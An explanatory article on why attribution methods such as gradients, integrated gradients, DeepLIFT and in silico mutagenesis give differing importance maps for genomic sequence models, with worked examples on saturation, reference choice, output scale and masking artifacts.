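# Why attribution methods disagree about the same sequence

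## Three things an importance score can mean

An attribution method scores each input of a machine-learning model by its importance to one of the model's predictions. When the input is a sequence, such as a stretch of DNA, a protein or a sentence, the method scores every position, and the list of scores is called an importance map. Two methods applied to the same model and sequence often produce quite different maps, sometimes even marking different positions as important.

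Two maps of the same sequence can disagree without either being wrong, because "importance" has several meanings and the common methods measure different ones. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) compared the main methods on networks for tabular data and put the disagreement down mostly to how each method measures an effect, and much less to differences in explanation quality. Three of these measures matter most for sequences: how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, how it responds when a position is replaced, and how much a position contributes to the difference between the output and the output for a reference input.

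### Sequence models and their inputs

Researchers have studied the problem most closely in regulatory DNA, the parts of the genome that control when and how strongly cells use their genes. Much of that control comes from transcription factors, proteins that bind DNA and raise or lower gene activity. Each factor recognises a motif, a short, somewhat variable pattern of letters.

A sequence-to-function model takes a DNA sequence and predicts a laboratory measurement, such as how strongly a given factor binds to the sequence or how accessible the DNA is to proteins. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) calls these models the workhorse of the field. A current example is Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, which takes a million letters at once and predicts 5,930 human "tracks", each showing one kind of measurement along the genome (Avsec,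 Latysheva and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*).

A network needs numbers, so the usual first step is one-hot encoding. Each position becomes four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the other three. For example, G becomes (0, 0, 1, 0). As Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code*, this avoids putting the letters in any order. Numbering them 1 to 4 would rank T above A. A sequence of L letters becomes a table x of 4L numbers, where x(i,b) is the number at position i for letter b. Proteins work the same way, with twenty numbers per position.

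Attribution also needs a single output number, f(x). That takes a decision when the model predicts thousands of tracks, and Nagai and colleagues warn that the way one boils a predicted profile down to one number can strongly affect the map. For a model that predicts a probability p there is a further choice. Such a model first computes an unbounded score, the logit, and then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

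p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)), or equivalently logit = log(p / (1 − p)).

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of these methods, uses f for the logit in classification models. We do the same here unless the text mentions probabilities.

The maps come in two common forms. *Basset*, a 2016 paper on predicting DNA accessibility, shows heat maps with a column for every position and a colour for the predicted effect of each alternative letter. It also summarises each column with a loss score (the largest decrease any mutation causes) and a gain score (the largest increase). The other form is the sequence logo, which shows the letters of the sequence in a row, each as tall as its score, with negative ones below the line. A motif that the model uses tends to appear as a run of tall letters among short ones.

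### The definitions

**Local sensitivity** is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes under a very small change of one input number:

g(i,b) = ∂f/∂x(i,b), taken at x.

The gradient measures how fast the prediction would change if an input value moved slightly from its present value. This is a slightly strange measure for DNA, since no molecule has 0.99 of an A and 0.01 of a G at one position. The gradient still exists because the network is a smooth enough function of its inputs. A single backward pass computes the whole gradient, which is a large part of its appeal.

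**The counterfactual effect** is the change in output when a position really takes another value and the rest of the sequence stays put:

d(i,b) = f(x) − f(x with letter b at position i).

An importance score can describe what the model would have predicted if a letter had been different. Each position in DNA has three answers, one for each alternative letter. In silico mutagenesis (ISM) computes all of them by running the model on every single-letter variant, which takes 3L extra runs for a sequence of L letters. Other versions delete or mask the position instead.

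**The reference-relative contribution** starts from a second input x′, the reference or baseline, and shares out the difference between the two predictions. The scores s(i) have to satisfy

s(1) + s(2) + … + s(L) = f(x) − f(x′).

An importance score can mean how much of the gap between this prediction and the reference prediction a position accounts for. Completeness requires the scores to add up to that gap. Infinitely many sets of scores meet this requirement, so a method also needs a rule for dividing the gap among positions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced one such rule, integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT is another.

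Rates and contributions can rank inputs differently, even in a linear model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which capital after ten years is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would have contributed $105,000 of the final capital and the second $10,000, measured from a reference of zero. The contributions rank the investments in the opposite order from the gradients, and both rankings are correct.

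One-hot encoding removes this difference because a letter that is present always has the value 1, and multiplying a rate by 1 doesn't change it. So for DNA, we can ask when all three quantities are equal.

### A model in which all three agree

The model to try is an additive one. Every position contributes a weight that depends on its own letter, and the output is the sum:

f(x) = c + Σ w(i,b) · x(i,b), summed over all positions i and letters b.

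Biologists commonly use this form to describe how a transcription factor binds DNA. For example, A, C, G and T might have weights 2, 1, 0 and 1 at a position where the sequence has an A.

| Letter | Weight, which is also the raw gradient | Gradient minus the mean over letters | Output lost if this letter replaces A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (present) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| G | 0 | −1 | 2 |
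| T | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The raw gradient for the A is 2, but that number means very little on its own. Adding 5 to all four weights and subtracting 5 from the constant c raises the gradient to 7 but leaves every prediction the same, because every sequence has exactly one letter at this position. Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, call this a gauge freedom, a term from physics, and an additive model has one at each position. Only the differences between letters stay the same under the shift, so interpreting the weights requires a convention, such as making the weights at each position sum to zero. The original weights are 2, 1, 0 and 1, and subtracting their mean of 1 gives the A a centred gradient of 2 − 1 = 1. The shifted weights, 7, 6, 5 and 6, give the same result, 7 − 6 = 1.

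The contribution is measured against a reference, here a "uniform" position with 0.25 in each of the four slots. The model's output there is the average weight, (2 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1, so the position contributes 2 − 1 = 1. This score is the sum over all four slots. The A slot rises by 0.75 and contributes 1.5, the C and T slots each fall by 0.25 and contribute −0.25, and the G slot contributes 0 because its weight is 0. Plotting only the slot of the letter that is present therefore gives 1.5 instead of 1.

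That leaves mutation. Replacing the A costs 1, 2 or 1, depending on the new letter, and the mean is 4/3. The extra third comes from the averaging. Let there be K letters with mean weight m, and let the letter present have weight w. The mean mutation effect is

(1/(K − 1)) × the sum of (w − w(b)) over the K − 1 other letters.

Including the present letter in the sum adds w − w = 0, so the sum can run over all K letters, which makes it Kw − Km. The mean effect is therefore

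K/(K − 1) × (w − m).

The factor is 4/3 for DNA and 20/19 for proteins. The derivation doesn't require an additive model, because the same algebra holds when the model's predictions for the K versions of the sequence replace the weights. In any DNA model, the two ways of averaging mutation effects therefore differ by a factor of exactly 4/3 at every position.

Both ways are in use. *Decoding exon inclusion in the human brain reveals more divergent splicing mechanisms* defines the ISM score as the prediction minus the mean over all four letters, which gives 1 in the example. *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic* takes the negative mean effect of the single-letter variants, which gives 4/3. The two scores differ by a constant factor, which doesn't change the shape of a map or the ranking of its positions but would matter when comparing the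 heights of two logos.

In a real network, centring the gradient has a second justification. The four numbers at a position always sum to 1, so all real sequences lie on a flat surface inside the larger space of possible inputs, and training doesn't constrain what the network does off that surface. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, therefore split the gradient into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it, and discard the second part. The direction at right angles is (1, 1, 1, 1), so discarding that part is the same as subtracting the mean. In the example, (2, 1, 0, 1) splits into the arbitrary part, (1, 1, 1, 1), and the centred gradient, (1, 0, −1, 0). The uncentred gradient points about 55 degrees away from the surface. In the networks that Majdandzic and colleagues trained on synthetic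 DNA, between 10 and 20 percent of positions had angles above 45 degrees. ISM needs no such correction, because it feeds the model only real sequences.

### Where the agreement stops

The three quantities agree in the example because the effect of a letter doesn't depend on the rest of the sequence. The slope is the same everywhere, so the effect of a full replacement is the slope times the size of the change, and there are no joint effects to divide among the letters.

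Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this for five methods, including gradient times input, integrated gradients and the removal of one input at a time. They asked when the scores of any group of inputs add up to the change in output on removing that whole group. This holds for groups of every size only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task at hand, and in that case all five methods give the same result. Intuitively, one score per input can't also record how the inputs act together. They found nearly linear behavior in a very shallow network for judging the sentiment of film reviews. Each word contributed more or less independently of its context, so all the methods were practically equivalent.

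Attribution methods can disagree even when the function is just a product of two inputs. Sarpong and Commey use f = x₁ · x₂ at the point (1, 1), which can represent two motifs that work only together. Both gradients are 1. Setting either input to zero also lowers the output by 1, so the two removal effects add up to 2 although the whole output is only 1. Integrated gradients with a reference of (0, 0) gives each input 1/2. All of these numbers are correct. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) rewrites fourteen methods as different rules for distributing such joint effects among the inputs.

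So agreement is guaranteed only for additive models, though maps can also agree for other models, either approximately or at a particular input. If two correctly computed maps disagree after centring, then the model is not additive, or the maps use different references or scales.

Changing the reference is enough to change an importance score, even when the model is additive. The A in the worked example contributes 2 when measured from an all-zero input, the same as its raw gradient, but 1 when measured from a C and 0 when measured from another A. Koenen and Wright show the same effect with an input that has an average value of 2 and is added directly to the output. Its contributions average about 2 when measured from zero, but scatter around zero when measured from the input's own average.

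The scale on which a score is measured is easier to overlook. Suppose the logit is additive and replacing the A with a G lowers it by 2. If the logit starts at 0, the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.12. If it starts at 6, the same mutation in the same model lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.982, a drop about 25 times smaller. *PlantDeepSEA, a deep learning-based web service to predict the regulatory effects* gives users a mutation's effect as both a difference in probabilities and a difference in log-odds. *Rethinking peptide developability with sequence-only models* reports logit differences, partly because they are less sensitive to the flattening of probabilities near 0 and 1.

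How far a real model departs from additivity has to be measured, because it can depend on the training task as well as the architecture. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* compares two networks of identical design that distinguish protein-coding RNA from non-coding RNA. One was trained only to classify, while the other was also trained to output the protein sequence. Of several gradient-based approximations to ISM, the best on the network trained to translate did substantially worse than the worst on the classification-only network.

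### Who uses the maps

Biologists use importance maps to find motifs, judge genetic variants and check what a model has learned. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) surveyed 3,575 papers on interpretable machine learning in genomics and found that 86 percent relied on a single method without justifying the choice. In their own audit of five methods on DNA models, the methods agreed only weakly. Readers of most of these papers therefore see one of the three quantities and cannot tell how the others would have looked.

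For a variant, the natural quantity is the counterfactual effect, preferably of the particular letter change. In the worked example, changing A to C lowers the prediction by 1 and changing A to G lowers it by 2. A patient has one specific change, so the average of 4/3 doesn't describe any patient's mutation. Avsec and colleagues used this approach on a DNA insertion found in some leukaemia patients that raises the activity of the gene *TAL1*. They ran ISM on the sequence with and without the insertion and compared the results with the known binding motif of the transcription factor MYB.

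Someone looking for motifs wants to know which stretches of sequence support the prediction. This is closer to a contribution, or to the effect of removing a whole stretch. *Functional motif detection via in silico ablation using AlphaGenome* measures the effect of removal by cutting out a candidate motif, joining the ends, and comparing AlphaGenome's predictions before and after. Both kinds of score describe the model. Zhao and colleagues strictly distinguish predictive importance from biological necessity, which requires an experiment on the DNA itself to establish.

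The choice of quantity can probably do the most damage in auditing. According to *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026), researchers increasingly use attributions to argue that a genomic model has learned biology rather than an artefact, often by showing that the high scores overlap a known motif. But a gradient measures only the slope of the output, so it can be close to zero all along a motif that has already pushed the output as high as it will go. An auditor who relies on gradients could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model ignores that motif.

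## What a gradient measures, and why saturation makes it vanish

The saliency map, the simplest importance map based on gradients, comes from image recognition. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used it to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a network's score for a class, such as "dog". In a linear model this ranking is easy, because the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it well very close to any one image, and the weights of that function are the gradient.

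So they ran the network once forwards and once backwards, took the absolute value of the gradient at every pixel, and kept the largest of the three colour values. A high score marks a pixel where a very small change would move the class score a lot. They tested the maps by using them to locate objects. The error rate was 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner of that year's competition, although their network had learned only from class labels, without object positions. That is respectable for such a simple method, but the test only requires the sensitive pixels to lie on or near the object, so it is weak evidence that the scores have the right sizes.

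Saliency maps are still used for DNA. *WTKO-CNN* (2026) compares accessible DNA in normal cells and cells with a gene knocked out. It computes the gradient of the class logit for 600-letter sequences and selects the three highest-scoring positions in each. Losing the gradient's sign by taking absolute values matters more for DNA than for images, because a letter that raises the prediction then looks the same as one that lowers it.

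A gradient is measured in units of output per unit of input. With one-hot encoding, one unit of input is a whole letter, but the gradient gives the slope only for a tiny step away from the present value. Reading a gradient of 2 on the logit scale as meaning that the letter is worth 2 logits assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole unit.

### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the value of its input. The product can be positive or negative and has the units of the output. In an image, a pixel with the value 0 always scores 0, however much the network depends on it being dark. In a DNA input, three of the four numbers at each position are 0, so only the letter that is present can have a nonzero score.

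Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as an estimate of what would happen if the input were zero. The estimate follows the tangent line from the present value x down to 0:

f(input at 0) ≈ f(input at x) − gradient × x.

Rearranging gives gradient × x ≈ f(input at x) − f(input at 0). The right-hand side is the difference in output from a reference of zero. The user never chose this reference, but the method implies it, as *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out.

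An all-zero reference is odd for DNA because four zeros don't represent any letter or mixture of letters. The scores also depend on the same arbitrary shift in the weights that raised the gradient of the A from 2 to 7 in the earlier example. Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) recommend subtracting the mean weight at each position of the network's first-layer filters and adding it to the constant term. This leaves all predictions unchanged, but gives an all-zero position the same effect on the first layer's sums as an average over the four letters.

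They also showed that layer-wise relevance propagation reduces to gradient times input when the units are piecewise linear and the calculation includes the constant terms. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network in proportion to each unit's input. Under those conditions, agreement between the two methods' maps adds no evidence, because both methods compute the same quantity.

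### Averaging over noise

*SmoothGrad* (2017) tackles a different complaint, that saliency maps look noisy. It adds random noise to the input, computes the gradient, repeats this n times and takes the average:

(1/n) × the sum of ∂f/∂x at x + ε₁, x + ε₂, …, x + εₙ.

Averaging gradients gives the gradient of the averaged function, so with enough samples SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, in the same units as an ordinary gradient. Blurring removes slopes that vary between nearby points and keeps those that the points share.

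The noise also makes some inputs invalid. *AdaptGrad* (2024) found that these samples affect almost every SmoothGrad map of an image, and put the share of noise they introduce at up to about 12.6 percent. The problem is more basic in DNA, because adding continuous noise to a one-hot sequence practically never gives another sequence.

### One feature that saturates

Saturation needs only one feature. Suppose a model predicts the probability

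p = sigmoid(10x), where sigmoid is the function that turns a logit into a probability,

and x is 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent. With the feature present, p is 0.99995. The gradient is 10 × p × (1 − p), which comes to about 0.00045, and since x is 1, gradient times input is also 0.00045. Yet removing the feature lowers p to 0.5, a drop about 1,100 times as large as the gradient suggests.

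Both numbers are correct. Near x = 1 the curve is almost flat, so reducing the feature slightly barely changes the output. The curve is steeper at lower values of x, and at x = 0 the gradient is 2.5. In this model, the gradient is largest where the prediction is least certain and nearly zero once the feature has made it almost certain.

Smoothing doesn't help much. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the level Majdandzic and colleagues used on DNA, SmoothGrad would give about 0.00075. Raising the standard deviation to 0.5, half the size of the feature, would give about 0.13, still well short of 0.5.

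The error depends on how much the curve bends and how far one moves along it. *GAUGE* (2026), a method that uses gradients to judge how much a classifier should rely on filled-in data, shows that the gradient's estimate of a replacement's effect is off by at most half the largest curvature along the step times the step's squared length. This bound is tiny for a tiny step, but swapping one DNA letter for another always has a squared length of 2, however well the model predicts.

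### The choice of output

The model above isn't curved at all if one looks at its logit, which is simply 10x. Here are the same feature and the same model with three choices of output:

| Output | Value at x = 1 | Value at x = 0 | Gradient at x = 1 | Drop when x becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.99995 | 0.5 | 0.00045 | 0.50 |
| Log of the probability | −0.00005 | −0.69 | 0.00045 | 0.69 |
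| Logit | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

On the logit scale, the gradient and the removal effect are both 10, and the disagreement is gone.

The logarithm in the middle row undoes the squashing only near p = 0. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives this for cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which is minus the log of the probability p of the correct answer. Its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, so it vanishes as p approaches 1, whereas the gradient of the log-odds does not. The paper is about tracing predictions back to training documents rather than input positions, but the algebra at the output is the same.

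When a model ends in a sigmoid, the gradient of the probability p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. Because p(1 − p) is one number for the whole sequence, it shrinks every position by the same factor, so the probability and logit saliency maps have the same shape and rank the positions identically. A saturated final sigmoid therefore can't explain why a gradient map shows one motif and misses another in the same sequence. It can, however, distort comparisons between sequences. If a motif has the same logit gradient in two sequences, one with a logit of 2 and the other with a logit of 10, its probability gradient is about 2,300 times larger in the first. Averaging probability gradients over a dataset would give almost no weight to the sequences about which the model is most confident.

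With more than two classes, even the shape can change. The usual final step is then the softmax, which turns one logit per class into probabilities that sum to 1. From its derivative, which *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) gives in matrix form, the gradient of the probability of class c is

p(c) × [gradient of logit c − average gradient of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities].

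A position that raises every class's logit equally has a positive score on the logit map and a score of zero on the probability map. When Simonyan and colleagues generated images to illustrate a class, they maximised its unnormalised score rather than its probability, because lowering the other classes' scores also raises the probability. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) suggest a compromise in which one keeps the logits but subtracts a position's mean contribution over all classes. The reasoning is the same as for one-hot inputs. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between classes have a fixed meaning.

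Papers still differ in which quantity they take the gradient of. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* describes logit gradients as the more common choice in research on explanations, but uses the negative log-probability to connect its results to the theory of training.

The choice of output also affects methods that measure contributions. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, compares each unit's activation with its value for a reference input, and its scores add up to the difference in output. Their 2017 example uses a probability sigmoid(x₁ + x₂) and a reference where both inputs are 0, so the probability starts at 0.5. If x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, the probability is practically 1, and x₁ gets the whole increase of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the probability is still practically 1, and each input gets 0.25. The score for x₁ halves even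 though x₁ has doubled, because the two inputs now share the same increase of 0.5. The contribution of x₁ to the logit is 50 in the first case and 100 in the second, which is why Shrikumar and colleagues compute scores for the logit.

The logit is usually the better scale for finding the features that support a prediction, because it doesn't level off as evidence accumulates, so strong evidence doesn't hide other evidence. But equal falls in the logit can change the probability by very different amounts, as the previous section showed, and that difference matters to someone who has to act on the probability. Using the logit also removes only the flattening at the last step. Flat stretches remain inside the network, for example where either of two inputs is enough to saturate a hidden unit.

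### The threshold jump

Gradients can also make a feature look far too important. Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive sum and output 0 for a negative one. In their 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single unit with a constant term, or bias, of −10:

y = max(0, x − 10).

At x = 9.9, the output and the gradient are both 0, so gradient times input is also 0. At x = 10.1, the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times input is 10.1. Increasing the input by 0.2 therefore raises its score from 0 to about a hundred times the unit's output.

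The number comes from the implied zero reference. The tangent line at x = 10.1 falls to −10 at x = 0, but the unit's actual output there is 0. The scores add up to the output if the bias is assigned −10, but the bias has no position in the sequence, so the map doesn't show it. Scoring x by the actual change in output from the reference gives 0.1.

In the same paper, Shrikumar and colleagues looked for this effect in simulated DNA. They placed up to three copies of the motifs of two transcription factors, GATA1 and TAL1, in random sequences of 200 letters, and trained a network on three yes-or-no questions: whether both motifs were present, whether GATA1 was, and whether TAL1 was. They then compared the importance of each stretch resembling a motif with the log-odds score of its match. Under gradient times input, importance rose abruptly at a score of about 7 and changed little above it, so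 weak matches, such as a chance CAGTTG in place of CAGATG, could get unduly high importance. The rise was more gradual under DeepLIFT and integrated gradients.

This test used the background letter frequencies as the reference instead of the implied zero, so a sensible reference doesn't remove the jump. How often it matters depends on the task. On handwritten digits, gradient times input did about as well as integrated gradients at identifying which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another, and the authors inferred that saturation and threshold jumps were uncommon there.

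### Slopes where there are no sequences

One-hot input also adds noise unrelated to the curve's shape. As the previous section explained, part of the gradient points off the surface on which the four numbers sum to 1. Majdandzic and colleagues remove that part by subtracting the mean of the four gradients at each position. They needed to know whether this makes maps more accurate or only changes them.

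To find out, they used 20,000 synthetic sequences of 200 letters with motifs at known places. Positive sequences contained three to five motifs from a small core set, and negative sequences contained motifs from a pool that also included 100 background motifs. They trained four network designs, combining a shallow or deep network with one of two types of first-layer unit, and repeated every training run 50 times from different random starting weights. Then they compared the maps with the true motif positions, before and after the correction, for saliency maps, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and a variant called expected gradients.

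The correction helped consistently, but reports differ on how much. Majdandzic and colleagues call the improvement substantial. In an earlier version with much the same test, *Statistical correction of input gradients for black box models*, Majdandzic and Koo (2021) call it "small, but significant" and, later in the paper, quite modest.

Majdandzic and Koo scored attribution maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores point in the same direction. They showed that the gain at a position can't exceed 1 − cos(angle), where the angle is between the gradient and the surface of valid inputs. At positions inside motifs, the angles centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 25 degrees, and an angle of 25 degrees allows a gain of at most 0.09. An angle of 60 degrees allows 0.5, but only about 5 to 15 percent of positions exceeded 60 degrees in the 2023 tests, so most positions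 have little to gain.

Many of the larger angles were in the background between motifs, where the correction lowered false peaks. Lowering these peaks probably helps someone reading a logo more than slightly improving the motif.

Nobody knows the true map for real binding data, so Majdandzic and colleagues used the average saliency map of 50 separately trained networks as a stand-in. They again found improvements at positions with large angles. This test covers only random noise. Averaging cancels errors that differ from network to network, but it would keep any error that all 50 share, such as a gradient that vanishes because every network has saturated on the same motif.

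The correction takes one line of code and rarely made a map look worse in the reported results, so there is little reason to leave it out. One-hot encoding still limits what it can do. Subtracting the mean removes a bad direction from the gradient but doesn't change the input at which the gradient is computed. With SmoothGrad, that input is still a noisy one that corresponds to no sequence. Even an ordinary gradient, after correction, describes a step towards a mixture of letters. The training data contain only whole letters, so they constrain the predictions for those but leave the slope between them fairly unconstrained.

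That freedom may help explain a result in *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods* (Labelson, Tripathy and Koo, 2021). On synthetic DNA, networks that predicted better on new sequences did not necessarily have better saliency maps. Well-tuned regularisation, which constrains training to discourage overfitting, could produce networks with both good predictions and good saliency maps.

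### The missing GATA

In a real network, it is hard to tell which of these problems has affected a map. In a simulation from their 2016 paper, for example, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise 200-letter DNA sequences that contained both of the patterns GATA and CAGATG. The negative examples contained only one of the two, once or twice. The network ranked a random positive example above a random negative one about 91 percent of the time. For a plotted sequence with both patterns, DeepLIFT gave large scores to both, but gradient times input missed GATA.

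The experiment doesn't establish that saturation caused the result, although the paper opens by arguing that gradients fail on flat stretches. Gradient times input was computed on the value before the final nonlinearity, which rules out a saturated output. The hidden units were PReLUs, which multiply negative values by a learned factor instead of setting them to 0 as ordinary ReLUs do. A unit on its negative side therefore generally still has a slope, though it could be close to zero.

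The two methods treat the network's linear layers identically and, with the reference used here, its pooling layer too. The PReLUs are therefore the most likely source of the difference between the maps, because the gradient uses the slope at the present value and DeepLIFT uses the average slope between the reference and the present value. The units that respond to GATA may have been on a nearly flat side of the PReLU, or the slopes along several paths through the network may have cancelled. A more mundane possible cause is weight centring. The first layer's weights were centred for DeepLIFT, but the paper doesn't report whether they were also centred for gradient times input. Without centring, the gradient map would contain an arbitrary constant at every position.

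They also didn't report deleting the GATA and running the network again, so it's unclear how much the prediction for this sequence depended on it. We also can't tell from a single plotted sequence how often the miss occurs.

Their 2017 simulation with GATA1 and TAL1 partly repeats the test, and makes saturation of a single feature seem less likely to be the full explanation. When the task was to predict whether both motifs were present, gradient times input sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less, even in sequences that contained both. But so did integrated gradients and the basic version of DeepLIFT, which can both handle a single saturated feature. The misses disappeared with a version of DeepLIFT that treats positive and negative contributions separately in the fully connected layer, where the network combines its evidence for the two motifs.

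Both simulations used small networks that are now about ten years old. A more recent comparison, *GrAInS* (2025), used attributions to choose which input tokens should guide the steering of language and vision-language models, and found integrated gradients more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad. We would expect this result if saturation were common in large models too, but the comparison didn't separate saturation from other problems with gradients.

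## What happens to the prediction when a position is changed

In silico mutagenesis (ISM) avoids the problem of flat slopes by changing whole letters and running the model again. It compares the model's output for the original sequence with its output for every variant made by replacing one letter with one of the three others. A sequence of L letters has 3L such variants, each differing from the original by one letter. *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic*, for example, mutates 80 positions of each promoter (the stretch of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene), which gives 240 variants per promoter.

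ISM needs no reference sequence and assumes nothing about the shape of the function. Nair, Shrikumar and Kundaje say in *fastISM* that it faithfully represents the model's response to mutations at individual positions, and note that researchers use it as a benchmark for other attribution methods. But two ISM maps of the same prediction can differ, because the user has to choose what to substitute for the original letter and how to summarise the effects.

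### From three effects to one score

An importance map has room for one number per position, and ISM produces three. Suppose the substitutions at three positions lower the output by these amounts, where a negative loss is a rise:

| Position | Output lost with each new letter | Mean loss | Largest change | Mean size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
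| 3 | 2.5, −2.5, 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Position 2 ranks first by mean loss, position 1 by largest change and position 3 by mean size. The model and the mutations are the same in every column.

Published papers use several of these summaries. *OpenSpliceAI provides an efficient modular implementation of SpliceAI* uses the mean loss over all four letters. *A deep learning approach to identify gene targets of a therapeutic* uses the largest change at each position, measured in the model's training error instead of its output. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* keeps only the mutation that moves the prediction furthest towards the opposite class.

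A summary based on the strongest mutation can give a high score to a letter that does nothing special. In one protein-coding RNA plotted in that last paper, the highest score fell early in the coding region, where several mutations would create a stop codon (three letters that end the protein). The score reflects what a mutation would create, and the present letters matter only because they aren't a stop codon. This summary is useful for finding places where a mutation could do harm. For finding motifs, the mean is probably safer, because it is high only when most substitutions hurt or one hurts a great deal. But the mean hides positions like the third one in the table, so the three separate effects are worth keeping.

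### Replacing, masking, shuffling and deleting

Substituting a letter always gives a sequence that a cell could contain. But the new letter can have effects of its own, as the stop codons did. Masking is meant to avoid this by replacing letters with N, the symbol for an unknown letter. *The Dark Regulome* (2026) masks whole annotated elements of the genome and feeds the masked sequences to a genomic language model, which predicts DNA letters from their surroundings. With one run per element, all 30,448 maskings took about 90 minutes.

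N is also an input to the network, though, and has its own effect on the prediction. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* describes a model that recognises binding sites of the factor CTCF in 512-letter sequences. The average prediction was 0.676 for intact sequences and 0.555 with 32 letters masked, but it rose to 0.767 with 128 masked. A sequence made up entirely of N scored 0.596, so the model classified it as a binding site. The equivalent model for another factor, MAX, gave the same sequence 0.032. An effect measured by masking therefore combines the loss of the original letters with the model's response to N, which varies between models.

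Masking can also change how a model divides up its input. DNABERT-2, a DNA language model, groups neighbouring letters into tokens of varying length. On average it used 111.5 tokens for a 512-letter sequence, 142.3 after 20 letters were replaced with N, and 445.9 after 300 were replaced. Some of the change in output may come from the new grouping. HyenaDNA doesn't have this problem because it uses one token per letter.

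Shuffling a window of the sequence keeps the letters but destroys their order, so it has little effect if the model relies on the mix of letters rather than their order. The size of the window also matters. *Identifying DNA Sequence Motifs Using Deep Learning* (2023) disturbed 1, 5 or 10 neighbouring letters at a time in the input to a model of splice junctions, the places where cells cut and rejoin RNA, and saw a clear difference in accuracy with 10.

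Random DNA is another possible replacement. *Context-aware sequence-to-function model of human gene regulation* uses it to knock out likely binding sites. This method works only if the model treats random DNA as neutral, and some models don't. In *Recovery Rates*, the models for the factors TBP and SP1 gave random sequences higher average scores than real binding sites, 0.983 against 0.745 for TBP and 0.946 against 0.917 for SP1. With such a model, replacing a site with random DNA could easily leave the prediction unchanged or raise it.

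Deletion removes letters and closes the gap, which shifts every later letter. The measured effect then includes the effect of any change in the spacing between motifs. In a protein-coding RNA, losing one letter also changes how the cell groups all the later letters into threes. A model with a fixed input length needs extra letters at the end to replace the deleted ones. Deletion also gives identical neighbours the same score, because removing any one A from AAAA leaves the same sequence.

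Insertions and deletions also make it harder to compare maps from before and after the change, because they shift the letters that follow. *motifbreakR v2*, which describes a tool for scoring how variants affect motifs, calls defining a coherent coordinate system the biggest challenge in handling insertions and deletions. A motif created by an insertion may have no position in the original genome, so the tool gives its position relative to the edges of the insertion.

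No single sequence used to replace a motif is neutral in every model. Averaging over many random or shuffled replacements at least reduces the effect of any one that happens to contain another motif.

### Unfamiliar inputs

One substitution in a long sequence usually leaves it looking much like the training data. A sequence with a long run of N or a heavily shuffled region may look quite different, in which case training has done little to determine the model's output. *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) tested how well 12 genomic language models predicted the effects of fairly ordinary mutations in unusual sequences. Accuracy fell sharply as the starting sequence became less probable according to the model. These models learn which sequences are likely, so the result may not apply to models that learn to predict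 a laboratory measurement, but it is a reason to be wary of ISM on artificial sequences.

Avsec and colleagues trained the version of AlphaGenome that they use for variants to reproduce the predictions of earlier versions on sequences with artificial mutations. As a result, mutated inputs resemble the model's training data. But the training targets for those inputs were the earlier models' predictions, not measurements on mutated DNA, so the final model can reproduce their errors.

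### The model's output and the cell

Even on a familiar input, ISM measures how the model's output changes, and the cell may respond differently. Avsec and colleagues compared AlphaGenome's predictions with measured effects on gene expression for 17,675 combinations of variant, gene and tissue. The rank correlation was 0.50 for signed effects but only 0.10 for their absolute sizes. AlphaGenome was therefore much better at predicting whether a variant raises or lowers expression than which variants have large effects. It did better on DNA accessibility, with ordinary correlations of 0.74 for signed effects and 0.45 for absolute sizes.

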